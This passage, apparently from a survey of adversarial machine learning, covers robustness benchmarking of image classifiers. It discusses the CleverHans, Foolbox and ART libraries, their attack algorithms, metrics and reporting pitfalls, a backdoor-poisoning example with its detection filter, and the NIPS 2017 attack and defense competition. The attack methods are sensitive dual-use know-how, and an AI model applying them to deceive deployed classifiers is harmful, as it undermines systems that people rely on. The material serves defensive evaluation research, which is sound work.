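The Model object also determined how much the attacker knew, because an attack could compute gradients only through what the Model contained. Suppose a defense smooths each image before a network classifies it. If the user puts the smoothing inside the Model, the attack computes gradients through it too. If the user wraps only the network, the attack is built against an undefended model, and testing its images on the defended one is a transfer attack. A results table would show the same attack name in both cases.

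Adversarial training was the only defense that Papernot and colleagues described in the v2.1.0 report. It relied on generate() returning an expression. The training code could put that expression into the loss and compute new adversarial examples from the current weights at every step:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(x_{\mathrm{adv}}, y).$$

The library's first tutorial had users train a network on MNIST, attack it with FGSM, retrain it on FGSM examples and attack it with FGSM again. The last step could show only that the network had become resistant to FGSM.

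### From one attack to eleven

The project's release notes, CleverHans' *Releases*, show how the library grew:

| Release | Attacks added | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| First release, September 2016 | FGSM | Tutorial on adversarial training |
| v1.0.0, November 2016 | JSMA | Fixes for two bugs that affected benchmarks |
| v2.0.0, August 2017 | Carlini and Wagner, black-box attacks | Model and Attack classes, virtual adversarial training, starter files for the NIPS 2017 competition |
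| v2.1.0, June 2018 | SPSA | More options for the elastic net attack, 64-bit numbers to prevent numerical instability |

The black-box attack used a substitute model, as AdversariaLib had. The attacker sends chosen inputs to the target, trains the substitute on the labels the target returns, and computes adversarial examples on the substitute. Kumar and Mehta cite misclassification rates of 84% to 96% for this method against online services from MetaMind, Google and Amazon.

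The v2.1.0 report describes eleven attacks. Besides the seven in the previous section, these are the momentum iterative method, the elastic net attack, feature adversaries and SPSA. The release notes record the addition of only four of the eleven, so a reader cannot tell from them which attacks were available when an earlier paper was written.

The momentum method divides each gradient by its mean absolute value, adds the result to a running total and steps along the sign of the total. The elastic net attack adds a second penalty to Carlini and Wagner's objective, equal to β times the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels (the L1 norm). Setting β to zero gives their L2 attack. The feature adversaries attack pushes an inner layer's response to one image towards its response to another.

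SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, does not need the model's gradients. It draws a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, evaluates the loss at two points on either side of the image, and estimates the gradient from the difference:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(x+hv,\, y) - L(x-hv,\, y)}{2h}\; v.$$

A single estimate is crude. For the three-input classifier, whose score has gradient (2, −1, 0.5), the draw v = (1, 1, 1) gives an estimate of (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which has the wrong sign for x₂. But the average over all eight possible draws is exactly (2, −1, 0.5). By default, the library evaluated 128 inputs for each update. According to the documentation, SPSA is useful when a model has no gradients or when they "do not point in useful directions". From June 2018, users could therefore choose to run SPSA to detect defenses that only made gradients misleading.

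Anyone could propose an attack for CleverHans. Its maintainers, Goodfellow, Papernot and Ryan Sheatsley (also of Pennsylvania State University), asked contributors to coordinate new features on a mailing list, follow TensorFlow's coding style and sign Google's contributor agreement. None of these rules required contributors to show that their code reproduced an attack's published results.

CleverHans credited contributors as authors. The maintainers' recommended citation had five names for v1.0.0 and 25 for v2.1.0. The later list includes inventors of several of the attacks: Carlini, Kurakin, Yinpeng Dong (the momentum method) and Jonathan Uesato (SPSA). Their involvement is some reason to trust the code, since an attack's inventor knows best how it should behave. The list also includes Jonas Rauber, who led the rival library Foolbox.

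### Why the code had to be the reference

Faults in the library's first two months supported Papernot and colleagues' warning that a good score may reflect only "a weak implementation". In v1.0.0, the maintainers fixed a fault in the loss function that had made both training and adversarial examples less effective, and another fault that could make the measured accuracy too high. Anyone who had tested a defense with the first release might have overstated its robustness.

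These faults might never have been found in a private script, but someone found them in the public library, and the maintainers could tell every user at once. Until then, everyone who used the library had the same faults, so agreement between their papers would have been no evidence that the numbers were right.

The report could not serve as the standard because its FGSM formula omitted the sign function. The report warns about weak implementations, and anyone who wrote the attack from its formula would have produced one. In the three-input example, the original attack with ε = 0.10 brings the score to zero. With the cross-entropy loss, the printed formula lowers it only from 0.35 to 0.13, because it multiplies ε by a gradient whose largest entry is 0.83. That gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so the formula would hardly change the input to a model that gave the right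 answer a probability of 0.9999.

### Versions and reporting rules

The maintainers asked authors who published a benchmark to follow four rules:

- Use a numbered release of the library.
- Use the latest release or, when comparing with an earlier paper, the one used in that paper.
- Name the attack.
- Report every setting that affects how the attack behaves.

CleverHans release numbers follow semantic versioning, in which a change to the first number normally means that existing code may stop working. CleverHans also required a new first number when a bug fix changed benchmark results, which is why the November 2016 release was v1.0.0 and not v0.2. Two papers that used v2.0.0 and v2.1.0 should therefore have comparable results.

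The maintainers applied the rule in version 3.0.0, released in November 2018. They announced that many attacks had become stronger and that users should not compare results from 2.x with results from 3.x. The release also made the use of logits and probabilities consistent. Carlini and Wagner had shown that the choice between the two can decide whether an attack works. Six days later, the maintainers released v3.0.1, changing only the last part of the version number, although it fixed PGD's ε argument and the threshold at which SPSA stops early, both of which can affect whether an attack succeeds.

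The second reporting rule put comparable results ahead of stronger attacks. An author in 2019 who wanted to compare a new defense with one from 2017 could follow the rule by running the old 2.x attacks, which the maintainers by then considered weaker. Testing both defenses with the new release would have been better, but that required working code for the older defense, which authors often had not published.

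### The model sentence

Papernot and colleagues also gave authors a sample sentence to imitate, which describes testing a method with CleverHans v2.1.0 and obtaining 97.9% accuracy on a test set modified by FGSM with a max-norm ε of 0.3. The project's README has the same sentence with 71.3%. That figure was already in v1.0.0 and is still in the copy of the v4.0.0 README at Ecosyste.ms, so it was only a placeholder.

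The maintainers improved the README's wording between v1.0.0, which gave an "eps of 0.3" without a norm, and v2.1.0, which has "max-norm", another name for L∞. By then FastGradientMethod also supported L1 and L2, under which an eps of 0.3 sets a very different limit. On a 784-pixel MNIST image, an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an L2 distance of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, 28 times an L2 budget of 0.3.

The sentence still leaves out the range of the pixel values. An ε of 0.3 is 30% of the range if pixels run from 0 to 1, 15% if they run from −1 to 1, and about 0.1% if they run from 0 to 255. It also leaves out whether the attack kept pixels within that range. FastGradientMethod did not do so by default, so it could make a black pixel darker than black, a value no image file could contain.

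The attacker's knowledge is also unstated, so the reader cannot tell whether the attack had access to the whole defense or only to the network inside it, or whether it computed its examples on a different model. The accuracy on unmodified images is missing too, so an accuracy of 71.3% could mean a large loss or almost none.

Most seriously, the model sentence includes no attack other than FGSM. At the same ε of 0.3, PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 6.3 percentage points below the FGSM figure. An author who followed the model sentence would have missed that difference. By 2018 the maintainers had good reason to choose another example, because Goodfellow had co-written *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, which advised against measuring robustness with one-step attacks that use the true label. The library's default labels addressed label leaking but did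 not make one-step attacks any stronger.

### The claim of assurance

Papernot and colleagues promised that users "can be assured" of a robust model. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the written version of a keynote lecture, ends with a narrower version of this promise, that by benchmarking with CleverHans "you can be sure that your model is robust to the best known attacks".

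To see where the reasoning breaks down, let M be the accuracy of a model f that attack a leaves standing at a given ε, and let RA be the true robust accuracy. Then

$$M_a(f) = \mathrm{RA}(f) + g_a(f),$$

where g is the share of images for which an adversarial example exists within ε but the attack misses it. Standard code fixes a, but the claim of assurance also needs g to be close to zero. For FGSM on Mądry and colleagues' network, g was at least those 6.3 points, with the attack working exactly as intended.

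The gap between measured and true robust accuracy depends on the model as well as the attack, so a comparison can rank two defenses in the wrong order even when both are tested with the same release and settings. Suppose defense A has a true robust accuracy of 40% and the attack misses adversarial examples for another 50% of images, while for defense B the figures are 80% and 5%. A then scores 90% and B scores 85%, although B is more robust.

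CleverHans included many of the strongest attacks, but its default settings did not run all of them at full strength. For Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, the default was 5 rounds of search with up to 1,000 steps each. That is at most 5,000 steps, a fortieth of the number Carlini and Wagner used when they compared loss functions. With these defaults, even a correct implementation of the attack could give a much weaker test.

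Goodfellow was more cautious in the rest of the lecture than on its last slide. He acknowledged that accuracies under attack are usually upper bounds. He also covered gradient masking, in which a defense denies the attacker a useful gradient without moving the decision boundary to a safe distance. Such a defense can withstand the white-box attacks in a library and still fail on adversarial examples made for another model. He added that many defenses had seemed to work even against attacks designed for them, but that other researchers later broke them.

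Goodfellow also argued that the outcome depends on who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks or find preprocessing that removes them, and usually wins. If the defender does, the attacker can study the finished defense, and Goodfellow called it "extremely difficult" for the defender to win under those conditions. Testing against a public library is close to the case where the attacker moves first. The library's attacks compute new gradients on each model, but their algorithms are fixed, so anyone designing a defense can download them and adjust the design until the attacks fail. Several defenses from the following two years withstood the standard attacks but failed against attacks that other researchers wrote specifically for them.

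## Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 2017 to 2020

CleverHans users who ran FGSM or PGD had to choose ε, and a result at one ε gave little information about any other. In 2017, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, working in Tübingen, Germany, released Foolbox, a library whose attacks did not need a chosen ε. They argued in *Foolbox v0.8.0* (2017) that the minimum perturbation is the most comparable measure of robustness, so each attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. IBM Research released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018, which has defenses, detectors and robustness metrics as well as attacks.

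### The five parts of Foolbox

Foolbox has a separate module for each part of an attack:

- The model takes an input and returns predictions and, if it has them, gradients.
- The criterion decides which inputs count as adversarial.
- The distance measures the size of the change.
- The attack searches for an adversarial example, given the other three parts, an image and its label.
- The adversarial object stores the result, along with the original image, the distance and the model and criterion that produced it.

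Version 0.8.0 could load models from six frameworks: TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Theano, Lasagne and MXNet. The attacks worked on NumPy arrays, and the model object passed these to the framework and returned the results. The same attack code could therefore test both PyTorch and TensorFlow models, which removed one reason for their scores to differ.

A special model object combines the predictions of a target network with the gradients of a substitute. An attack on this object follows the substitute's gradients and checks each candidate on the target, which makes it somewhat stronger than a transfer attack that computes its examples without querying the target.

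The default criterion is misclassification. A stricter one, for data sets with many similar classes, requires the original class to drop out of the model's top k guesses. Other criteria set a probability threshold. In one of Foolbox's *Examples*, the user asks for an image that a network will classify as a scoreboard with a probability of at least 0.5, and L-BFGS finds one with a probability of 0.83. Stricter criteria generally require larger perturbations, so two minimum perturbations are comparable only if they were found under the same criterion.

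The first version of Foolbox offered two distances, the mean squared and the mean absolute change per pixel. These correspond to L2 and L1, so it had no built-in way to measure the L∞ size of an FGSM perturbation. Later versions added L∞, but according to the Foolbox documentation page *Gradient-based attacks*, FGSM still used the mean squared distance by default. Users who kept that default when comparing FGSM with DeepFool were measuring both in L2, the norm DeepFool was designed for.

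Both distances divide pixel values by their legal range. The attacks' ε is also relative to that range, so an ε of 0.1 means 10% of it whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, according to Foolbox's *FAQ*. This removed an ambiguity in the CleverHans model sentence. Rauber and colleagues also asked authors to report the input samples, the criterion and the distance, none of which was in the CleverHans rules.

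### Attacks that choose their own step size

Foolbox's FGSM computes one gradient and then tries increasingly large steps until the model makes an error. This search can find errors that a single step of fixed size misses. Suppose a network misclassifies an image when the step is between 0.05 and 0.08 but classifies it correctly at 0.10. FGSM with a fixed ε = 0.10 fails on that image, while Foolbox's version succeeds at 0.05.

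The iterative attacks tune their step size in a similar way. To save computing time, attacks with many settings tune only some of them, so their results still depend on the default values of the others.

Because the search continues until it succeeds or reaches its limit, accuracy after the attack is almost meaningless. One of the library's examples runs FGSM on 16 ImageNet images, 15 of which the network classifies correctly. Accuracy then falls to zero, as it would for a much more robust network if the search went far enough. The two networks would differ in the distances between the original images and their adversarial versions.

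Foolbox records a distance of zero for an image that the model already misclassifies and an infinite distance when the attack fails. A single failure therefore makes the average infinite, which is a problem because Rauber and colleagues defined robustness as an average. The median stays finite as long as the attack fails on fewer than half of the images. The library's example prints the minimum, median and maximum distance and counts the failures separately.

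### How the measure decides the winner

Suppose two models are tested on the same ten images. Model A's exact minimum perturbation is 0.05 on all ten, while model B's is 0.02 on five and 0.12 on the other five.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minimum perturbation | 0.05 | 0.07 | B |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 | 100% | 50% | A |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 | 0% | 50% | B |

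The reason for the disagreement is easiest to see from the curve of robust accuracy against ε. The mean minimum perturbation equals the area under that curve:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(x_i) = \int_0^\infty \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

Model A's curve stays at 100% until ε reaches 0.05 and then drops to zero, so the area under it is 0.05. Model B's curve stays at 100% until 0.02 and then at 50% until 0.12, so its area is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.07. Robust accuracy at a single ε is the height of the curve at that ε. B has the larger area, but A has higher robust accuracy when ε is between 0.02 and 0.05.

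If the attacker cannot change a pixel by more than 0.03, A is the better choice and the area is irrelevant. The average is more useful when nobody knows the attacker's limit. Researchers later measured such reversals among real defenses.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that one run of a minimum-norm attack gives the robust accuracy at every threshold, since the user only has to count the minimum perturbations larger than that threshold. A test at a single threshold does not measure these distances. At ε = 0.03, for example, a model scores 100% whether its first error lies at 0.031 or at 0.5. An author who publishes only the mean distance also leaves out the individual distances.

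### Many attacks, and what each one needs to know

Rauber and colleagues advise running many attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation, which requires comparing the results image by image. If one attack finds distances of 0.04 and 0.10 on two images and another finds 0.09 and 0.05, each attack averages 0.07, but the smaller distance for each image averages 0.045.

The same three researchers soon published evidence for this advice in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017). They compared their new Boundary Attack with three gradient-based attacks by median squared L2 distance per pixel. A lower distance means a stronger attack.

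| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | ImageNet, VGG-19 network (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

A different attack performed best on each data set. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran with its inventors' default settings, and more tuning might have improved its results on ImageNet. But most people who test a defense also use the defaults, and anyone who relied on that attack alone would have overestimated VGG-19's median squared distance threefold.

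The Boundary Attack uses nothing except the model's final label. It starts from an image that is already adversarial, such as random noise, and moves towards the original in small steps:

1. Take a random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original image the same.
2. If the result is still adversarial, take a small step towards the original.
3. If that is adversarial too, continue from there. Otherwise, try again from the previous point.

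The attack adjusts the length of its steps as it goes. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much at that scale, so the attack takes shorter steps.

Foolbox v0.8.0 divided its attacks into "gradient-based" and "blackbox" ones. The term "blackbox" obscures a large difference between attackers who see the model's probabilities and those who see only its answer. Brendel and colleagues replaced this division with categories based on the information an attack needs. Gradient-based attacks need the gradients, score-based attacks need the probabilities or logits, and decision-based attacks need only the final label. Transfer attacks formed a separate category because the attacker needs data to train a substitute model.

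Brendel and colleagues used these categories to explain why so many defenses seemed effective. A defender can stop gradient-based attacks by adding a step that has no useful gradient. Score-based attacks usually estimate the gradient from small differences in the scores, so some randomness in the model is enough to disrupt them. Training on examples from several other models had stopped most transfer attacks. None of these measures necessarily moves the decision boundary further from the image, and a decision-based attack tests the position of that boundary. They reported that their decision-based attack broke defensive distillation.

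Randomness in the model was also a problem for Foolbox, because an image that is adversarial on one run may not be on the next. Users were supposed to make sure their model always gave the same output for the same input, so the library was a poor tool for testing defenses that rely on randomness.

### ART and its classifier wrappers

Nicolae and colleagues designed ART for researchers who run large experiments and for developers who build and deploy secure applications. Many developers do not use neural networks. Version 1.0.0 supports nine machine-learning libraries, including scikit-learn and three libraries for gradient-boosted decision trees, and it accepts any Python function that returns predictions.

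The user first wraps the model in a Classifier object. The basic wrapper only has to return predictions, which is enough for black-box attacks. Models with gradients get a wrapper that also provides the gradients for white-box attacks, and tree models get one that gives access to the trees. The Boundary Attack can therefore attack a random forest, but PGD can't do so directly because it needs gradients.

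The Classifier can also hold a list of preprocessing defenses. ART applies them before every prediction and computes gradients through them, so attacks target the defended model by default. In CleverHans, attacks did this only if the user had put the defenses inside the Model object.

ART approximates the gradient when a defense has no useful one. Feature squeezing, for example, stores each pixel value with fewer bits. With 3 bits, ART rounds every value down to a multiple of 1/7, so 0.50 and 0.55 both become 3/7. A tiny change usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The quality of the approximation limits how well an attack on this defense can work.

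A second set of wrappers changes what an attack receives from the model:

- **Expectation over transformation** averages predictions and gradients over many random transformations of the input. This allows attacks on models that transform their inputs at random.
- **Gradient estimation** replaces the true gradient with an estimate based on a limited number of predictions.
- **Randomized smoothing** is a defense. It turns a model that classifies well under Gaussian noise into one with certified robustness in L2.

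With the gradient estimation wrapper, PGD becomes a score-based attack. Its name in a results table would stay the same.

ART also changed some of the attacks. Its JSMA uses the softmax probabilities, so it can take the two pixels with the largest derivatives for the target class instead of searching all pairs. This takes much less computation, but it is the variant that failed against defensive distillation.

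ART's L∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps the name but differs more from the original. The 2016 attack searched for the smallest L∞ change (a minimum-norm attack), while ART's searches only within a limit ε set by the user (a fixed-budget attack).

### Defenses, detectors and poisoned data

ART v1.0.0 lists nine defenses, while CleverHans v2.1.0 documented one and Foolbox had none. Adversarial training can combine several attacks and by default replaces half of each training batch with adversarial examples. Gaussian augmentation adds noisy copies of the training images, and label smoothing makes the training labels less certain. The other six transform the input: feature squeezing, spatial smoothing, JPEG compression, thermometer encoding, total variance minimization and PixelDefend. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, and the last two are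 meant to reconstruct a clean image.

By the time v1.0.0 came out, other researchers had already broken several of the nine defenses with attacks designed for them, so inclusion in the library was not evidence that a defense worked.

ART also has three detectors, which flag suspicious inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly. Two are ordinary classifiers that the user trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples. One takes the images as input, and the other takes the responses of one of the network's layers. Both learn to recognize the attacks in that mixture, so a new attack may get past them. The third detector looks for anomalous patterns.

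Other tools deal with poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. An attacker might add pictures of the digit four with a small dot in one corner, all labeled as fives. The trained network then works normally until it sees a four with the dot, which it calls a five. ART's filter looks for such images in four steps:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the responses of the last hidden layer.
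2. Group the responses by the label that the network assigned.
3. Compress each group to a few dimensions and split it into two clusters.
4. Compare the clusters, for example by size, to judge whether one of them is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because the clustering method always produces two clusters, even from clean data. The filter relies on the network classifying real fives and dotted fours as fives for different reasons, which should produce different internal activations. Such a tool would be unnecessary in an attack library for image classifiers, but a developer who trains on data from strangers might need it. Government programs later used ART as well.

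### Four robustness metrics

Foolbox leaves the user with a list of distances. ART offers summary metrics, the first of which it calls empirical robustness:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p}{\|x_i\|_p},$$

where x′ is the attacked image and I contains only the images on which the attack succeeded. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used a similar ratio in the DeepFool paper.

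Leaving out failed attacks can reverse a ranking. Suppose the ten images in the earlier example all have the same norm and the attack never searches beyond 0.10. The attack then fails on the five images where model B's minimum perturbation is 0.12. ART leaves out these images, on which B is most robust, and averages the other five. B's score before the division falls to 0.02, below A's 0.05.

The metric also ignores mistakes on clean images. It counts an attack as successful when the model's prediction changes, whether or not that prediction was right, while Foolbox gives an image that is already misclassified a distance of zero. The metric makes sense only with an attack that looks for small changes. If FGSM runs with a fixed ε, every successful perturbation has an L∞ size of about ε, so the score mostly reflects the user's choice of ε. However, ART has a version of FGSM that increases ε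 in steps until the attack succeeds.

Two other metrics can be computed without running an attack. One of them, loss sensitivity, is the average L2 norm of the loss gradient, and a smaller value is supposed to mean a smoother, safer model. But a network trained with defensive distillation could get an almost perfect score without being robust, because its gradients often round to zero.

CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, estimates a distance around an image within which no adversarial example exists. It samples points near the image, measures how steeply the gap between two classes' logits changes at each one, and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest slope nearby. Dividing the gap at the image by that slope gives the estimated distance.

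For the three-input classifier, the score is 0.35 and the slope is √5.25 everywhere, so CLEVER gives 0.153, the exact L2 minimum. Adding the rectified linear unit from the BIM example makes the slope √8.25 wherever x₂ exceeds 0.45. CLEVER would then give about 0.122, which is below the true minimum of 0.154. But the estimate can be too high if the samples miss a steep region, so a CLEVER score does not prove a lower bound.

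The fourth metric applies only to ensembles of decision trees. It verifies their robustness instead of estimating it from an attack.

### Three catalogs compared

All three libraries had FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and some form of BIM. Beyond those four, their catalogs differed considerably:

| | Foolbox v0.8.0 (2017) | CleverHans v2.1.0 (2018) | ART v1.0.0 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks listed | 17 | 11 | 17 |
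| Others from the standard seven | L-BFGS | L-BFGS, Carlini and Wagner, PGD | Carlini and Wagner, PGD |
| Attacks in this catalog only | Random noise, blur, contrast reduction, single pixel, local search and others | Momentum method, feature adversaries, SPSA | Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, ZOO, universal perturbation, adversarial patch, rotation and shift, decision tree attack and others |
| Norms | L1 and L2, as averages per pixel | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | L0, L1, L2, L∞ |
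| Defenses | None | Adversarial training | Nine, plus three detectors and a poisoning filter |
| Models | Six frameworks | TensorFlow, including models built with Keras | Nine libraries, or any prediction function |
| Usual result | Minimum perturbation | Accuracy at a chosen ε | Either, plus four metrics |

The dates explain some of the differences. The first ART report appeared in 2018, but the report for v1.0.0 cites papers from 2019. PGD had been published only weeks before Foolbox's report came out in the summer of 2017. Carlini and Wagner's attack was almost a year old by then, but Foolbox did not include it, so the advice to run every available attack left out one of the strongest.

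Most of Foolbox's own additions, such as blur and low contrast, were not attacks in the usual sense, because they occur without an adversary. Rauber and colleagues may have included them because they worked partly in neuroscience and were interested in how machine perception differs from human perception. ART's additions covered more kinds of attacker. They included the adversarial patch, a printed picture that someone can place in a real scene, and the universal perturbation, a single change that works on many images.

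Even comparing which attacks and defenses the libraries include is error-prone. A table in the 2020 survey *Machine Learning in Python* does not list BIM or adversarial training for CleverHans v3.0.1, although Papernot and colleagues described both in the report on v2.1.0.

### Foolbox Native and the return of ε

The original Foolbox was slow because it supported every framework through NumPy. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) presented a complete rewrite, also called Foolbox 3, for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. The rewrite replaced NumPy with EagerPy, which gives the three frameworks a common set of commands, and it could attack whole batches of images at once. According to *EagerPy* (2020), this gave native performance from a single code base. Foolbox's developers considered ART slow for the same reason as their first version, since the two had similar designs.

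The rewrite also changed what the library measured. An early prototype, *foolbox-native*, did not guarantee that the images it returned were adversarial, so users had to check. In the finished version, users supply one or more values of ε. According to *Adding Adversarial Attacks*, a Foolbox guide for contributors, every attack returns its raw results, copies clipped to each ε, and a record of which images succeeded at each ε.

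Foolbox 3 has two main classes of attack. Fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM and PGD run once for each ε. Minimum-norm attacks such as the Boundary Attack run only once, and the library compares the distances they find with each ε on the list. Foolbox's official example, *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py*, runs PGD with thirteen values of ε from 0 to 1 and prints the robust accuracy at each. Foolbox had started with the minimum perturbation, but it now gave a rough curve of robust accuracy against ε, from which users could still take the value at a single ε.

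True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, but a curve measured with a separate PGD run at each ε can rise in places, because a run at a larger ε may miss an adversarial example that a run at a smaller ε found. Users can correct the curve by counting an image that fails at one ε as failing at every larger ε.

By default, PGD in Foolbox 3.0 takes 40 steps of ε/30, the same proportions that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, so it too can stop short of the far edge of the allowed range. Foolbox's version of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack allows nine rounds of 10,000 steps, 18 times as many steps as the default in CleverHans. The description "C&W, default settings" could therefore refer to either library's settings.

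### Torchattacks, AdvBox and SecML

Smaller libraries mostly followed the fixed-budget design. In Torchattacks, which works only with PyTorch, users set ε when they create the attack. An example in *adversarial-attacks-pytorch*, a guide to the library, creates an FGSM attack with ε = 0.007, slightly less than 2/255.

AdvBox also supports PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu. *Advbox* (2020) lists six attacks, the standard seven minus L-BFGS. The component that contains them is based on the first version of Foolbox. SecML, a Python library for machine-learning security, lets users run Foolbox attacks through its own classes. One of its tutorials runs PGD in L2 for 100 steps with a maximum perturbation of 0.2.

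The results of two papers, one using SecML and the other Foolbox, might therefore have come from the same attack code, including any bugs in it. Later audits found faults in several of these libraries.

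## The NIPS 2017 attack and defense competition

The libraries gave everyone the same attacks, but people who proposed a defense still chose and ran the attacks on it themselves. In 2017 Google Brain organized a competition in which different teams built the defenses and the attacks. It was part of NIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The organizers were Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, who had introduced the basic iterative method (BIM) a year earlier.

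Kurakin and colleagues explain that a defense can withstand every attack its inventor prepared and still fail against a new one that works in an unexpected way. A proof of robustness would rule this out, but deep networks are hard to analyze. The researchers saw a competition as a useful compromise because independent teams write the attacks and have a reason to make them succeed. They considered it less conclusive than a proof but much closer to real security conditions than a test by the defense's inventor.

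### Three tracks and one evaluation loop

According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track*, the conference accepted five of 23 proposed competitions. The attack and defense competition, one of the five, ran from July 4 to October 1, 2017, and offered no prize money. It had three tracks, for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses. In the targeted track, the organizers supplied a target class for each image.

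Teams uploaded their programs through Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, and the organizers ran them on 100 cloud machines. Teams could test their entries on 1,000 public development images in three optional rounds in August and September. The final round used 5,000 images that the organizers had kept secret.

The contest images were new photographs that were not in any public data set, so nobody could have tuned a program to them. The organizers labeled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Teams could therefore start from any published ImageNet network, but the images were unusually easy to classify. In the first round, one defense correctly labeled 97.9% of the unmodified contest images, compared with 79.8% on the standard ImageNet test. Later papers reused the contest's images and its largest allowed perturbation, 16/255.

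The evaluation had four steps:

1. Split the images into batches of 100 and draw an L∞ budget ε for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.
2. Give each batch and its ε to every attack program, which has 500 seconds to return the changed images.
3. Clip the returned images so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε.
4. Run every defense on every attacked batch.

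Because of the clipping, no team could gain by exceeding the budget. Teams also gained nothing by staying below it, since a successful change of 2/255 earned the same point as one of 16/255. Minimum-norm attacks therefore had no advantage in this fixed-budget test. The time limit averaged five seconds per image, which was too short to compute anything like the 200,000 gradients that Carlini and Wagner had allowed for one image.

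The attack programs finished before any defense ran and could not query the defenses, so attackers had to rely on transfer.

### How the scoring worked

Let D be the set of defenses, A the set of all attacks, and N the number of images. Image Iₖ has the correct label yₖ and, for targeted attacks, the target tₖ. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The scores for an untargeted attack, a targeted attack and a defense were

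$$S_{\text{untargeted}}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))\neq y_k\big],$$

$$S_{\text{targeted}}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k,t_k))= t_k\big],$$

$$S_{\text{defense}}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))= y_k\big].$$

All three scores are averages over every opponent and every image. They also combine results from the four perturbation budgets, so a defense's score is not its robust accuracy at any particular ε.

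A program earned nothing for an image it failed to process in time. If a program failed on any image, the organizers also excluded it when scoring the other side, so that no one gained or lost from an opponent's failure. The winning defense earned 691,044 points, for a score of 0.953, which implies that 145 of the 156 attacks counted. The same calculation for the attacks implies that 105 of the 107 defenses counted.

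After the contest, the organizers also computed worst-case scores, which did not affect the ranking:

$$W(d) = \frac{1}{N}\min_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big], \qquad W(a) = \frac{1}{N}\min_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))\neq y_k\big].$$

The first is a defense's accuracy against the attack that lowers it most. The second is an untargeted attack's success rate against the defense that lowers it most.

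### Results

The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. A team from Tsinghua University named TSAIL won all three tracks.

| Defense rank | Team | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
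| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organizers' baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defense misclassified fewer than 5% of the images on average, but 88% of them under one attack. Among the top four defenses, those with better average scores had worse worst-case scores. The defense in 24th place had the best worst-case score.

| Untargeted attack rank | Team | Average score | Worst-case score |
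|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| 2 | Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| 3 | Stanford & Suns | 77.4% | 27.2% |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% |
| 44 | FGSM baseline | 34.6% | 1.7% |

The baseline was a one-step attack that the organizers had provided as an example. The top five attacks had similar scores and were more than twice as successful as the baseline, but about half of the 91 entries scored below it.

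Targeted attacks were much weaker. The best one produced the target label 40.2% of the time, compared with 20.0% for a 20-step iterative baseline. Every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero, meaning that at least one defense never assigned the target label to any of its images.

### The baseline defense and its public weights

The baseline defense came from Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They had found that, in practice, training a network on one-step adversarial examples lowered the loss by bending the loss surface near each image, so that the one-step attack computed a poor perturbation, rather than by making the network robust.

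One such network, an Inception v3, misclassified 26.6% of images when the one-step attack used its own gradients, and 36.3% when the attack used the gradients of an undefended Inception v4. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so this result is a sign of gradient masking.

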